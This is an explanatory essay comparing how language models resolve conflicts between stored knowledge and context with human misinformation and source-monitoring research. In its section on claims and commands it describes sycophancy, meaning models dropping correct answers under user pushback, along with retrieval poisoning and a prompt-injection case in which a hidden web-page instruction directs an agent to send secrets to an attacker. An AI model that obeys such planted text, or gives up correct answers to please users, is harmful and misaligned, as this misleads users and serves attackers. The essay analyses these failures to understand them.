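# How language models choose between stored knowledge and conflicting context, and what this means for prompt injection and sycophancy

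## Stored knowledge and context: what conflicts, and what the right answer would be

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the program is good at predicting what comes next. In the process, a good deal of factual knowledge ends up in the weights. For example, given the words "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably continue with "Budapest" (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). That answer comes from the weights alone, without a search or a document to consult. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or the model's memory. A plainer name is stored knowledge.

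The other source is the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers. In a modern chatbot this includes much more than the user's question, and it can conflict with what is stored in the weights. If the weights yield Warsaw and a web page in the context contains the sentence "The capital of Poland is Kraków", the model must give one answer or the other, or mention both. What it does in such cases affects how chatbots handle recent news, whether they keep to a correct answer when a user objects, and whether a stranger can mislead or control them by planting falsehoods or orders in the material they read.

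### What the context contains

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task. Its context usually begins with standing instructions from the company that deploys it, followed by the conversation with the user, documents from a search, the output of tools, and perhaps notes the agent saved in an earlier session. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Unlike an email program, which has separate fields for the address and the message, the model has no separate channels for instructions and data.

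Developers help models distinguish sources of text with role tags, markers in the sequence that label the text after them as coming from the system, the user, the model itself or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what each tag should convey. A user tag marks outside text that needs a reply and may be hostile. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, and many models have a further tag for the reasoning they write before answering. A tool tag marks outside material, such as a web page, which the model should take into account but never obey.

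OpenAI's description of the message format for its gpt-oss models includes a sample system message with a knowledge cutoff (the date at which the training data ends) of June 2024 and a current date of 28 June 2025. From these two dates, a model can in principle work out that its stored knowledge lacks a year of news. The format's tags are less help with questions of fact, because they show who supplied a piece of text, not whether it is true.

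### Kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these conflicts into three kinds, and later researchers have largely kept this division.

In a context-memory conflict, such as the Polish case above, the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model asked who runs Amazon Web Services. The answer stored in its weights is Andy Jassy, but a document in the context names Matt Garman, who took the post in June 2024.

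In an inter-context conflict, two parts of the context contradict each other, regardless of what the model has stored in its weights. Liu and Roth cite a finding that Google returns conflicting evidence for a quarter of unambiguous factual questions. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types of conflict, including misinformation, claims from different dates and claims at different levels of detail. The seven models in that study tended to favour whichever evidence came earlier in the context, which is not a good reason to prefer it.

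Developers also call an agent's saved notes "memory", which is confusing, but these notes belong in this second group because the agent's software puts them back into the context as text. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly classes a conflict between an agent's saved memory and its saved procedures as inter-context conflict.

Intra-memory conflict occurs entirely within the model's weights, and it shows when the model gives different answers to the same question worded differently. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes it mainly to contradictions in the training data. Intra-memory conflict makes the other kinds harder to study, because a model that answers Warsaw to one phrasing and Kraków to another has no settled answer for a document to contradict.

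### Building a conflict test

Much of the evidence on context-memory conflict comes from one procedure. The experimenter asks a question with nothing else in the context, records the answer, then asks again with a contradicting sentence before the question. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated an earlier study of world capitals on 31 models, placing sentences such as "The capital of Poland is London" before a question asking for Poland's capital. They paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others and left out the few correct pairings, which gave 47,299 prompts.

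Counting the outcomes is mostly a matter of matching names. The experimenters let a model write up to ten tokens and looked for "Warsaw" or "London" in the result. As a check they also compared two probabilities directly:

P(London | prompt) against P(Warsaw | prompt)

The city with the higher probability counts as the model's choice. The model's context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which it gives the answer asserted in the context. This rate varies a great deal with the model and the wording of the prompt.

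The rate at which a model repeats an inserted claim means little unless the experimenter first asks the question without the contradicting sentence. Fouilhé and colleagues measured plain recall across six kinds of fact and found that the smallest model in the Pythia family answered 13% correctly, against 53% for the largest. When asked who wrote a book, Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights never answered correctly. Suppose a model knows 13 answers out of 100 and repeats the inserted claim in 90 cases. In at least 77 of those 90 it had no correct stored answer, so an experimenter who skipped the baseline would mistake the model's ignorance for deference to the context.

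Whether an item contains a conflict therefore depends on the model under test, as Xu and colleagues also point out, so the experimenter has to select items separately for each model. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) count a fact as stored only if the model gives the same answer across several paraphrases of the question and also rejects the alternative. They argue that a yes-or-no check would be inadequate because models tend to confirm whatever the questioner asserts, so the check would partly measure agreeableness. They regard the facts that pass their own test as a lower bound on what the model has stored.

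A more general worry about tests of this type is that they use false statements nobody would put on a web page, such as that Poland's capital is London. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in documents from real searches, and that synthetic test sets overstate how often models reject the context. The tests isolate the competition between stored knowledge and context well, but they are a poor guide to how often it arises in ordinary use.

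### Why neither source should always win

Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflict to two main causes, which call for opposite responses. One is that the model's stored knowledge is out of date. Argentina's men won the football World Cup in 2022, and a model with training data from the following years will have stored them as world champions. Spain then beat Argentina 1–0 in the final on 19 July 2026 (PBS News, *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0*, 2026). A document that reports this result is correct, even though it contradicts the model's weights.

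A model that always preferred its stored knowledge would keep denying such news. Something close to this happened in January 2026, after United States forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reports that when the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid hours later, it replied "That didn't happen." That version's training data ended in September 2024. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly with the right pages in its context. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the article concludes that the fault lay in the decision whether to search.

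The other cause is false information. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs, citing a contest that never took place. He says in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating his invention as fact. The models presumably had nothing stored about the matter, so this was not quite a context-memory conflict, but it illustrates the risk of always trusting the context.

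What a reader ought to do lies between these rules, and simple arithmetic shows where. Take a question with two candidate answers, and suppose that stored knowledge makes one of them 95% likely. That is odds of 19 to 1. A document then asserts the other answer. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

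P(document's answer is right | claim) / P(stored answer is right | claim) = (1/19) × P(claim | document's answer is right) / P(claim | stored answer is right)

The last fraction is how many times more likely the document is to make its claim if the claim is true than if it is false. It determines how much the document should shift the odds that the claim is true.

| Likelihood ratio | Odds, stored answer to document's answer | Stored answer | Document's answer |
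|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 to 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 9 | 19 to 9 | 68% | 32% |
| 19 | 19 to 19 | 50% | 50% |
| 99 | 19 to 99 | 16% | 84% |

On a question with two possible answers, a claim from a writer who is right nine times in ten has a likelihood ratio of 9. It should make the model less confident in its stored answer but still leave that answer more likely. A claim from a writer who is right 99 times in 100 has a ratio of 99 and should make the model switch answers. If the writer would make the claim whether or not it was true, as an advertiser might, the ratio is 1 and the model's confidence should not change, however fluent or detailed the page is.

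The same reasoning applies to repeated claims. If two pages each have a ratio of 9 and their writers checked the matter independently, the ratios multiply to 81 and the probability that the document's answer is right rises to 81%. If the second page merely copies the first, the ratio stays at 9 and the probability at 32%. Germain's hoax is a small example. A Business Insider reporter published a rival page that ranked herself first, but the chatbot she tried to fool kept naming Germain. He guessed that it helped to have his story on several sites, including the BBC's, although his BBC article had reported it as untrue.

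The starting figure of 95% should also depend on the kind of fact. Augenstein distinguishes between static facts, which never change, temporal facts, which change over time, and disputable facts, which depend on the point of view. A stored answer about who holds an office should lose weight as the training data ages, but one about the capital of medieval Poland need not. In her group's tests, however, contradicting text changed the models' answers more easily on static facts than on changing ones.

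This multiplication is a standard for judging a model's behaviour, and the model doesn't need to perform it explicitly. By that standard, neither keeping the stored answer nor accepting the context is always right. The same sentence should override the same stored answer when it comes from one writer but not when it comes from another. The right response therefore depends on judging where the text came from, which psychologists who study human memory call source monitoring.

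### Claims and commands

Several well-known failures of language models, including sycophancy, are failures to weigh a source properly. Sycophancy is agreeing with a user more than the evidence supports, and the form most relevant to stored knowledge is giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. If a user would type "I don't think that's right" whether the answer was right or wrong, the message has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The ratio is higher if the user gives a good reason or has direct knowledge of the matter, and changing the answer may then be correct.

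Retrieval poisoning exploits retrieval-augmented generation, a common design in which software fetches documents for a question and places them in the context before the model answers. The attacker plants false documents where the system will fetch them. Such a page deserves a ratio of 1 at best, and the attacker tries to make it look like a page that deserves 99.

Prompt injection occurs when a model obeys text from an untrusted source as if it came from someone entitled to give instructions. Ye and colleagues describe an agent that reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an attacker. Some researchers, such as Fouilhé and colleagues, use the term more loosely and speak of false information in prompt injections. The narrower meaning is useful because it distinguishes false claims from unauthorised commands, and the two need different defences.

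A command such as "Send the file" is neither true nor false, so the odds above don't apply to it. Whether a model should follow it depends on whether its writer has the authority to ask. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses a "Chain of Command" to assign every instruction a level of authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the first version of that document as requiring that instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs be "treated as information rather than instructions to follow".

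This kind of authority differs from reliability. A user has more authority than an encyclopedia page to give a model instructions, but the encyclopedia is more reliable on the capital of Poland. Treating a web page as information also doesn't establish that the information is true, so a model could refuse every planted instruction and still repeat every planted lie. Information and instructions are also sometimes hard to tell apart. "Refunds now go to the following account" is phrased as a claim, but it functions as a command to an agent that handles payments.

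### Following a claim and believing it

Some tasks require the answer that a document contains. Sun and colleagues built a test around the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, with a passage that blames the grooves on a dance party among tiny aliens. The dance party is the correct answer if the task is to copy out the passage's explanation, but not if the task is to answer from stored knowledge and disregard the passage. Models copied almost as well when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. But they did worse under conflict when they had to answer questions from the passage alone or ignore it, because stored knowledge influenced the first kind of answer and the passage influenced the second.

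A model follows a claim when it gives the answer that the context asserts. It believes the claim, in the behavioural sense that experiments can test, when it uses the claim as true elsewhere, such as in answers to other questions, in reasoning or in actions. A model that has read "The capital of Poland is London" and answers "London" may only be treating the prompt as a reading exercise. A follow-up question could ask which city an ambassador to Poland would normally live in. "London" would suggest that the model is relying on the claim, while "Warsaw" would suggest that it had only repeated it. The context-following rate includes only the first answer. That answer also doesn't imply any lasting change, because reading a prompt doesn't alter the model's weights. In a new conversation without the false sentence, the model can answer "Warsaw" again.

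## Misled eyewitnesses and the tracking of sources

A witness to a car accident may later hear or read something that contradicts their memory of it. This resembles a context-memory conflict, and psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. In what they call the misinformation effect, people's reports of an event change after they receive false information about it. In these experiments, "misinformation" means a false detail that reaches a witness after the event. *False memories to fake news* (Ruiz Iglesias, Benett et al., 2026) traces how researchers later came to use the word mostly for false statements on social media.

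### The stop sign and the yield sign

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed 195 students 30 colour slides of an accident, each for about three seconds. In the slides, a red Datsun drives up to a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the junction, and the rest saw a yield sign. They all then answered 20 questions about the slides. One question asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it waited at the stop sign or, in the other version, at the yield sign. The version given to 100 students named the wrong sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before from each pair.

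The students picked the right sign 75% of the time when the question had mentioned it, and 41% of the time when the question had mentioned the other sign. The misled students therefore did worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap of 34 points exaggerates the harm, because a question that names the right sign also works as a reminder. In a second experiment, 19 of 30 people (63%) chose correctly after answering a version of question 17 that mentioned no sign, compared with 13 of 30 misled people (43%). Twenty points is probably the fairer estimate, though the groups were small. With a different set of slides, a written account that changed a pair of skis to a shovel lowered accuracy by a similar amount, from 70.8% to 55.3%. Wiechert and colleagues repeated the study successfully in 2025, according to FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry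 in a public atlas of replications.

The timing of the misleading question also mattered. In the largest experiment, 648 students were tested up to a week after seeing the slides. Those who read the misleading question straight after the slides chose correctly 46% of the time, against 31.5% for those who read it just before the test. Students who had read nothing about a sign were already guessing after two days, so many of the misled students had presumably forgotten the sign and used the only answer they had, the one in the question. Loftus and colleagues supposed instead that a weaker memory is easier to alter, but after two days there was hardly any memory left to alter. Similarly, a test on a language model without a baseline cannot show whether the model gave up stored knowledge or had none to begin with.

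False information also made the students more confident. Those misled just before the test were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

An interviewer who agrees with a witness can add to the witness's false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, such as one that mentioned the robbers' car although the robbers had come on foot. People who answered on a form later reported an average of 1.08 of the five false details, against 0.54 for people who skipped the questions. The average was 1.82 among people questioned by a chatbot that praised and embellished their answers. A week later, the chatbot group's average was almost the same (1.84), but the average for people who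 had skipped the questions had risen to 1.02, so the chatbot's apparent effect had shrunk.

### What happens to the original memory

Loftus favoured the view that the new detail enters the memory of the accident and replaces the old one. If she was right, a misled witness no longer has any memory of the stop sign. But the 1978 paper allowed that memories of both signs might survive and compete.

It did try to exclude two simpler explanations. One was that people remembered the stop sign but chose the yield sign to please the experimenter. So Loftus and colleagues told people afterwards what the study was about and let them state what they had seen and what the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen wrongly, only two (12%) gave the correct account of both. The other explanation was that nobody had noticed the sign to begin with. But when 90 other people filled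 in a sketch of the scene right after the slides, 45% drew or named the correct sign, and more than half did so if the sketch already showed the car.

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Some witnesses never noticed the sign, or have forgotten it, and then learn about a yield sign from the question. They aren't trying to please anyone, and the question didn't damage their memory, but the test counts their answer as memory damage. McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore removed the planted answer from the test. People who had seen a hammer and read about a screwdriver had to choose between a hammer and a wrench.

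Some invented numbers show why this helps. Suppose 40 of 100 people remember the original object. In a group that read nothing misleading, the other 60 guess and 30 of them are right, so 70 people answer correctly. In a misled group, suppose 40 of those 60 remember the planted object and choose it whenever it is an option, while the other 20 guess. The last column also assumes real memory damage, with the planted object replacing the original for half of the people who remembered it.

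| Correct answers out of 100 | Not misled | Misled, no memory replaced | Misled, half of the memories replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted object is an option | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Planted object is not an option | 70 | 70 | 60 |

When a test includes the planted object among the options, misled people do worse whether or not they have lost the original memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test left that object out, so misled people would do worse only if they had lost the memory. They did practically as well as people who had not been misled, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misleading information leaves the original memory intact. That conclusion was probably a little too strong. Later experimenters who timed the answers found that misled people were as accurate as the others on the modified test but slower, so the planted detail does interfere with something.

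Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson proposed in 1989 that people remember the planted detail but misremember where it came from. In their experiment, people looked at a picture and then read a description that mentioned objects not in it. Some answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture, and they made the usual error of saying yes to objects mentioned only in the text. Others said whether each object came from the picture, the text, both or neither, and in this group the misinformation effect disappeared. Since both groups had read the same text, people evidently still had some information about where each object came from, but the yes-or-no question hadn't prompted them to use it.

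Lindsay and Johnson also had people read the misleading text before they saw the picture, and the effect still appeared. A text cannot overwrite the memory of a picture that its reader hasn't seen yet, so overwriting can't be the whole explanation. The accounts are compatible, though, and a group of 100 witnesses may well include some who forgot the sign, some who mistook the source and a few who answered out of politeness.

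### Inferring where a memory came from

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, turned this idea into a general theory. They argued that a memory usually comes without a label stating its origin. Someone who remembers a yield sign recalls an image or thought of one and infers its source from the details that come with it. These details include colours, sounds, place, time, feelings, and traces of mental effort, such as having tried to picture something. Memories of things seen tend to have more sensory detail and fewer traces of effort than memories of one's own thoughts.

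People mostly make this judgment quickly and without noticing, but they can also make it slowly, by asking themselves whether they could have seen the sign from where they stood or whether someone told them about it. Asking people for the source encourages the slower judgment, which would explain why Lindsay and Johnson's second group did so well.

Errors happen when a memory has qualities typical of another source. A witness who vividly pictures a yield sign while reading question 17 forms a memory with a colour and a shape, much like a memory of a slide. Loftus and colleagues had noticed something similar in 1978, when a false suggestion about a shovel misled fewer people than false suggestions about traffic signs. They guessed that this was because an imagined shovel rarely matches the one in the test picture, while stop signs all look alike.

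Johnson and colleagues applied the theory beyond the courtroom, to people who mistake another person's idea for a new one of their own and to readers who come to accept parts of a novel as fact. Reality monitoring is the special case of distinguishing what one perceived from what one only thought.

A reader who remembers a claim but has forgotten its source no longer knows which likelihood ratio to use in the previous section's odds calculation, and may treat an advertiser's claim as an expert's.

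### Warnings, and what happens when the source fades

Warning people that a text is unreliable can help them resist its errors. In 1982 Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Loftus found that witnesses who were warned just before reading a misleading account read more slowly and resisted its errors better, while a warning after the reading did little. But when Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay pooled the experiments on late warnings in 2014, they found that these warnings cut the misinformation effect, on average, to less than half its size without a warning.

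In a 1990 experiment, Lindsay told witnesses that nothing in the account they had read was correct, so any detail they remembered from it had to be wrong. After this warning, a witness who wanted to please him, or who trusted the account, would have avoided the planted details. Witnesses who had read the account straight after the slides and were tested two days later still reported some of these details as things they had seen. Those who read it two days after the slides, shortly before the test, could easily tell the two apart and did not make this mistake. This is good evidence that some witnesses really do confuse what they read with what they saw.

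Discounting can also wear off. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on questions such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. Some students read that the author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, others that the article came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda. At first the trusted source changed far more opinions. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, partly because students who had read the distrusted version now agreed with it more than they had right after reading it. The usual explanation for this delayed gain, called the sleeper effect, is that people remember the content for longer than its connection to the source. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found support for this explanation in 1953. When they reminded people after a delay who had been speaking, the difference came back.

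Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín reviewed the research in 2004 and found the sleeper effect mainly when people took in a message before learning that its source was unreliable. A reader who knows beforehand can dismiss the arguments one by one, which leaves less to persuade them later.

### Errors that contradict known facts

People's general knowledge, such as who invented the light bulb, is a closer parallel to what a language model has stored about capital cities than an eyewitness's memory of a sign seen for three seconds. Lisa Fazio, Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues have done the most relevant work on this kind of knowledge.

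In an experiment published in 2013, people answered general-knowledge questions and returned two weeks later to read short stories. Some of the stories contained errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. The readers then took another general-knowledge test and repeated errors from the stories even on questions they had originally answered correctly, including some they had answered with the highest possible confidence rating. The stories had about the same effect on known facts as on unknown ones, so knowing the right answer gave no measurable protection.

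This procedure is nearly the same as a good test of context-memory conflict. The final questions were about the world and didn't refer to the story, and the readers knew the story was fiction. A fiction writer can credit the light bulb to anyone, so the story's likelihood ratio was about 1 and it shouldn't have changed any answers.

Marsh and Fazio reported in 2006 that warning readers about errors in the stories didn't reduce their reliance on those errors, and neither did making the stories easier to read. Having readers press a key each time they noticed an error reduced that reliance but didn't eliminate it. Apparently people don't check fiction against what they know unless something makes them do it sentence by sentence. This is a different problem from mistaking something they read in a story for something they saw in a slide.

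### Reality-monitoring tests on language models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, gave a test of this type to six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families, using word lists from an earlier study of people. In half of the trials, the model received two words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received one word and had to generate the second. The model then had to label the second word as external (from the prompt) or internal (its own).

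When the question came within the same trial, the models identified their own words every time, but a model that always answered "internal" would do the same. In one version of the test, the smallest Gemma model also called about half of the supplied words its own. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, correctly recognised between 94% and 100% of the supplied words, so it could distinguish them from its own.

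Some of the errors on supplied words began with copying mistakes. In another version of the experiment, the smallest Gemma model wrote down a different word from the one it was given in 63% of the trials with supplied words. If it then labels that word as its own, the answer is arguably correct.

The second experiment delayed the question about sources until a model had worked through 10 or 20 word pairs in one conversation. Without feedback, the model correctly identified the source of 38% of its own words and 76% of the supplied ones. Ranjan and colleagues see this reversal as consistent with the theory of human memory in which perceived items carry richer detail and are easier to trace to their source after a delay. People given similar word pairs also tend to mistake their own words for supplied ones.

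There is a duller explanation, and their own analysis supports it. They calculated a standard measure called d′ (d-prime), which separates the ability to tell two sources apart from a mere preference for one answer:

d′ = z(share of own words called "internal") − z(share of supplied words called "internal")

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A model that answers "internal" equally often for both kinds of word scores 0, however high its accuracy on one of them. Without feedback, most of the models scored near 0, so the higher accuracy on supplied words came largely from a bias toward answering "external". One Gemma variant misattributed all of its own words in 376 of 400 conversations.

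Feedback after each answer nearly closed the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of word, bringing both to 57%. Average accuracy was also 57% without feedback, so across the six models feedback changed which answer they preferred but not their overall accuracy. The smallest Gemma model began to give systematically reversed answers.

Llama 3.3 was again the exception. Its d′ was 2.0 for the shorter lists, which would mean about 84% correct for a model with no preference, and 1.6 for the longer ones. Llama 3.3 differed so much from the other models that it is risky to generalise from this study to all language models, particularly as all six date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers also left the maximum context length at their software's default. If a conversation outgrew that limit, the earliest words may have dropped out of the context, leaving the model unable to identify their source.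 Llama 3.3's good results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the other models' weaker ones.

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested reality monitoring in six models that read both text and images. They injected a "thought" by adding a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as a dog, to the model's internal activity while it wrote its answer. Then they asked what it saw in the picture, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what that thought was. Only Gemma 3 27B reliably identified the injected concepts. With a plain grey picture, it named the concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, in 35% of trials, and it almost never reported a thought when none had been injected.

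The strength of the injection affected which source the model reported. When the added pattern was a tenth as strong as the existing activity, the model never described the concept as visible. At four tenths, it did so in 51% of trials, although it was shown only grey. This looks much like the human error of mistaking a vivid mental image for something seen. The experiment shows that a model can confuse the two, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in normal use, when nobody injects patterns into a chatbot.

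### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike a witness, who can't look at the slides again, a model can in effect reread every word in its context while it writes the answer. When it misattributes a word from 15 turns earlier, either it failed to use text that was still in its context or the software had removed that text. Neither is forgetting in the human sense.

Psychologists argued for years about whether misleading information overwrites a witness's original memory. In models it doesn't, because reading also leaves the weights unchanged. The sentence "The capital of Poland is London" can't overwrite what the model has stored, and deleting it from the context is like resetting a witness to the moment before the misleading question. It is still unclear why the model's answer changed. The model may have had no stored answer, treated the sentence as a more reliable source than it was, or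 interpreted the question as being about the sentence.

Role tags are another difference, because the human theory assumes that memories have no source labels, while a language model's context is full of them. A label helps only if the model uses it, and Ye and colleagues have examined whether models rely on the tags or on how the text reads. The tags are also coarse. If a model restates a claim from a web page in its own reasoning, the restatement is tagged as the model's own words.

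A model's stored knowledge has no source tags. Training adjusts the same weights for an encyclopedia article and a forum joke, and the model can't look up afterwards which of them a fact came from. The theory of human memory fits stored knowledge rather well.

### What the human theory predicts for models

The human evidence supports two conflicting predictions about how models treat well-known facts. If weak memories are easier to alter, as Loftus thought, models should keep to firmly stored facts and follow the context mainly on obscure ones. If models are more like Fazio and Marsh's readers, they will follow the context even when it contradicts firmly stored facts. Only tests on facts shown to be stored in the model's weights can decide between these predictions.

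If Lindsay and Johnson's explanation applies to language models, they should make fewer errors when they have to identify the source of each claim before answering. A model that correctly names a dubious web page as the source but still gives the same wrong answer would have a different problem, which is that it fails to discount a source it can identify.

A model that infers a text's source from the text's qualities should be easy to fool by imitating another source's style. It would treat a web page written like a user's request as if it came from the user, and one written like the model's own reasoning as if the model had produced it, whatever the page's tag. A change of style should make little difference to a model that relies on the tags.

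The results on warnings suggest that a general instruction to beware of errors will reduce the effect less than having the model check each claim as it reads, and that neither will eliminate it.

Delay should not in itself affect a model, because nothing fades from its context, so any effect of position needs an explanation other than forgetting. The seven models in the study of conflicting evidence described earlier favoured what came first, whereas witnesses were most vulnerable to what they had read last.

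The sleeper effect should likewise be absent while a claim and the reason to doubt it are both in the context. It should appear once software separates them, for example when an agent saves a claim in its notes but omits the source.

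## A document that contradicts a known fact

The best-known early tests of context-memory conflict seem to contradict each other. In 2021, researchers found that question-answering models often kept a learned answer when a passage gave a different one. In 2023, another group found that chatbots almost always switched to the passage's answer. The groups used different models, but they also wrote their passages differently and tested different kinds of stored answer.

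### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created false passages by swapping names in true ones. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage reported the 1917 declaration of war on Germany. They replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked again. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, so they knew it could find the answer there.

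Their main model was T5, an older Google language model, which they trained further on question-and-answer sets. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, T5 kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases. After training on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, it did so in up to 75%. In many other cases it gave neither answer. When an altered passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model replied "the oiled bird", although the phrase means "the crazy chicken".

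To compare conditions, the researchers calculated a memorization ratio, which ignores these stray answers:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

For T5 trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 27% on test questions whose answers were also answers to training questions, but only 1.5% on the rest. The model mostly repeated answers it had practised and hardly ever fell back on facts from its earlier, general training. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, made the same comparison with more realistic substitutes and also found a lower ratio for unpractised answers.

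The question training also affected how much T5 relied on a passage. It ignored passages more often if it had trained on poorly matched ones, which often lacked the answer. When Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data and counted the swapped name as correct, the ratio for practised answers fell from 27% to 2%. So T5's tendency to favour stored answers over the passage came largely from how it was trained.

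Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models without any such training. They suspected that when a name in a passage is swapped, the remaining text still gives clues to the original. In their example, a sentence calls London the capital of the USA but also mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The researchers therefore had ChatGPT write passages from scratch supporting the conflicting answer. One presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a royal palace and a government website. When the context held only such passages, ChatGPT's memorization ratio was 3.7% and GPT-4's was 8.9%.

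Many of these passages were true, however, because when a model's stored answer was wrong, the passage supported the right one. One passage, for example, correctly named Otto Preminger as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, while the stored answer was a different person. ChatGPT had initially answered 44.6% of the questions correctly and 44.4% wrongly, so following the passage probably led to the right answer about half the time.

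### When the context supports both answers

Xie and colleagues also gave models one passage supporting the stored answer and one contradicting it. ChatGPT chose its stored answer in 43.0% of cases and GPT-4 in 65.4%, rising to about 80% on the most popular subjects. They call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

That seems too harsh. Under the odds calculation in the first section, two opposing passages of equal reliability cancel out, so the reader should choose whichever answer was more likely before reading them. If GPT-4's stored answers about famous subjects are usually right, it should choose them nearly every time. ChatGPT's 43.0% is much higher than its rate when every passage opposed its stored answers, but it isn't a preference for them.

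The effects of passage order are harder to justify. Llama 2 7B chose its stored answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first, and 83% of the time when it came last. ChatGPT slightly favoured whichever passage came first, and order barely affected GPT-4's choices.

Passage length also mattered, but mainly for the unfamiliar answer. When the researchers cut the opposing passage to a bare statement of its answer, ChatGPT chose that answer in 18.8% of cases, down from 56.7% with the full passage. Shortening the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. An answer already stored in the model's weights apparently needs little support from the context.

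### One false sentence in several prompts

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that studies disagree because they mix three situations. A model may see a document on its own, see one after committing to an answer, or receive instructions that specify which source to use. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, varying the prompt to separate these situations.

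The questions came from PopQA, a test set about films, people and places that Xie and colleagues had also used. Judging by monthly Wikipedia views, a third of the questions were about little-known subjects, a third about famous ones, and the rest about subjects in between. Each question came with a false sentence that gave a randomly chosen wrong answer of the right type. For example, when the question is who directed the film *Supercock*, the correct answer is Gus Trikonis and the false sentence is "The director of Supercock is David Nutter."

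Each model first answered the question without any context. In a fresh conversation, it then received the false sentence followed by the question, with no other instruction. In another version, the conversation began with the question and the model's earlier answer, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees", gave the false sentence and repeated the question. Finally, for 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

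| Model | Correct without a document | Followed a lone false sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer | Followed it when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

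The last column apparently leaves out replies that matched neither name. Judging from the study's breakdown by fame, Claude and GPT-5.5 each gave the false name on only about 5 of the 100 questions. DeepSeek's 53.4% looks odd in the table because its total includes replies that matched neither name, which made up about a quarter of its replies. Without them, its rate would be about 72%, much the same as when it was told to use its own knowledge.

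A subject's fame made little difference to how often models followed a lone sentence, except for Llama, which followed it in 94.7% of cases on little-known subjects and 72.0% on famous ones. Fame mattered much more once a model had given its own answer. Claude's rate was then 95.3% on little-known subjects and 71.7% on famous ones, GPT-5.5's was 94.6% and 71.0%, and Gemini's barely differed between the two. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for famous subjects, but its table gives that rate for little-known ones.)

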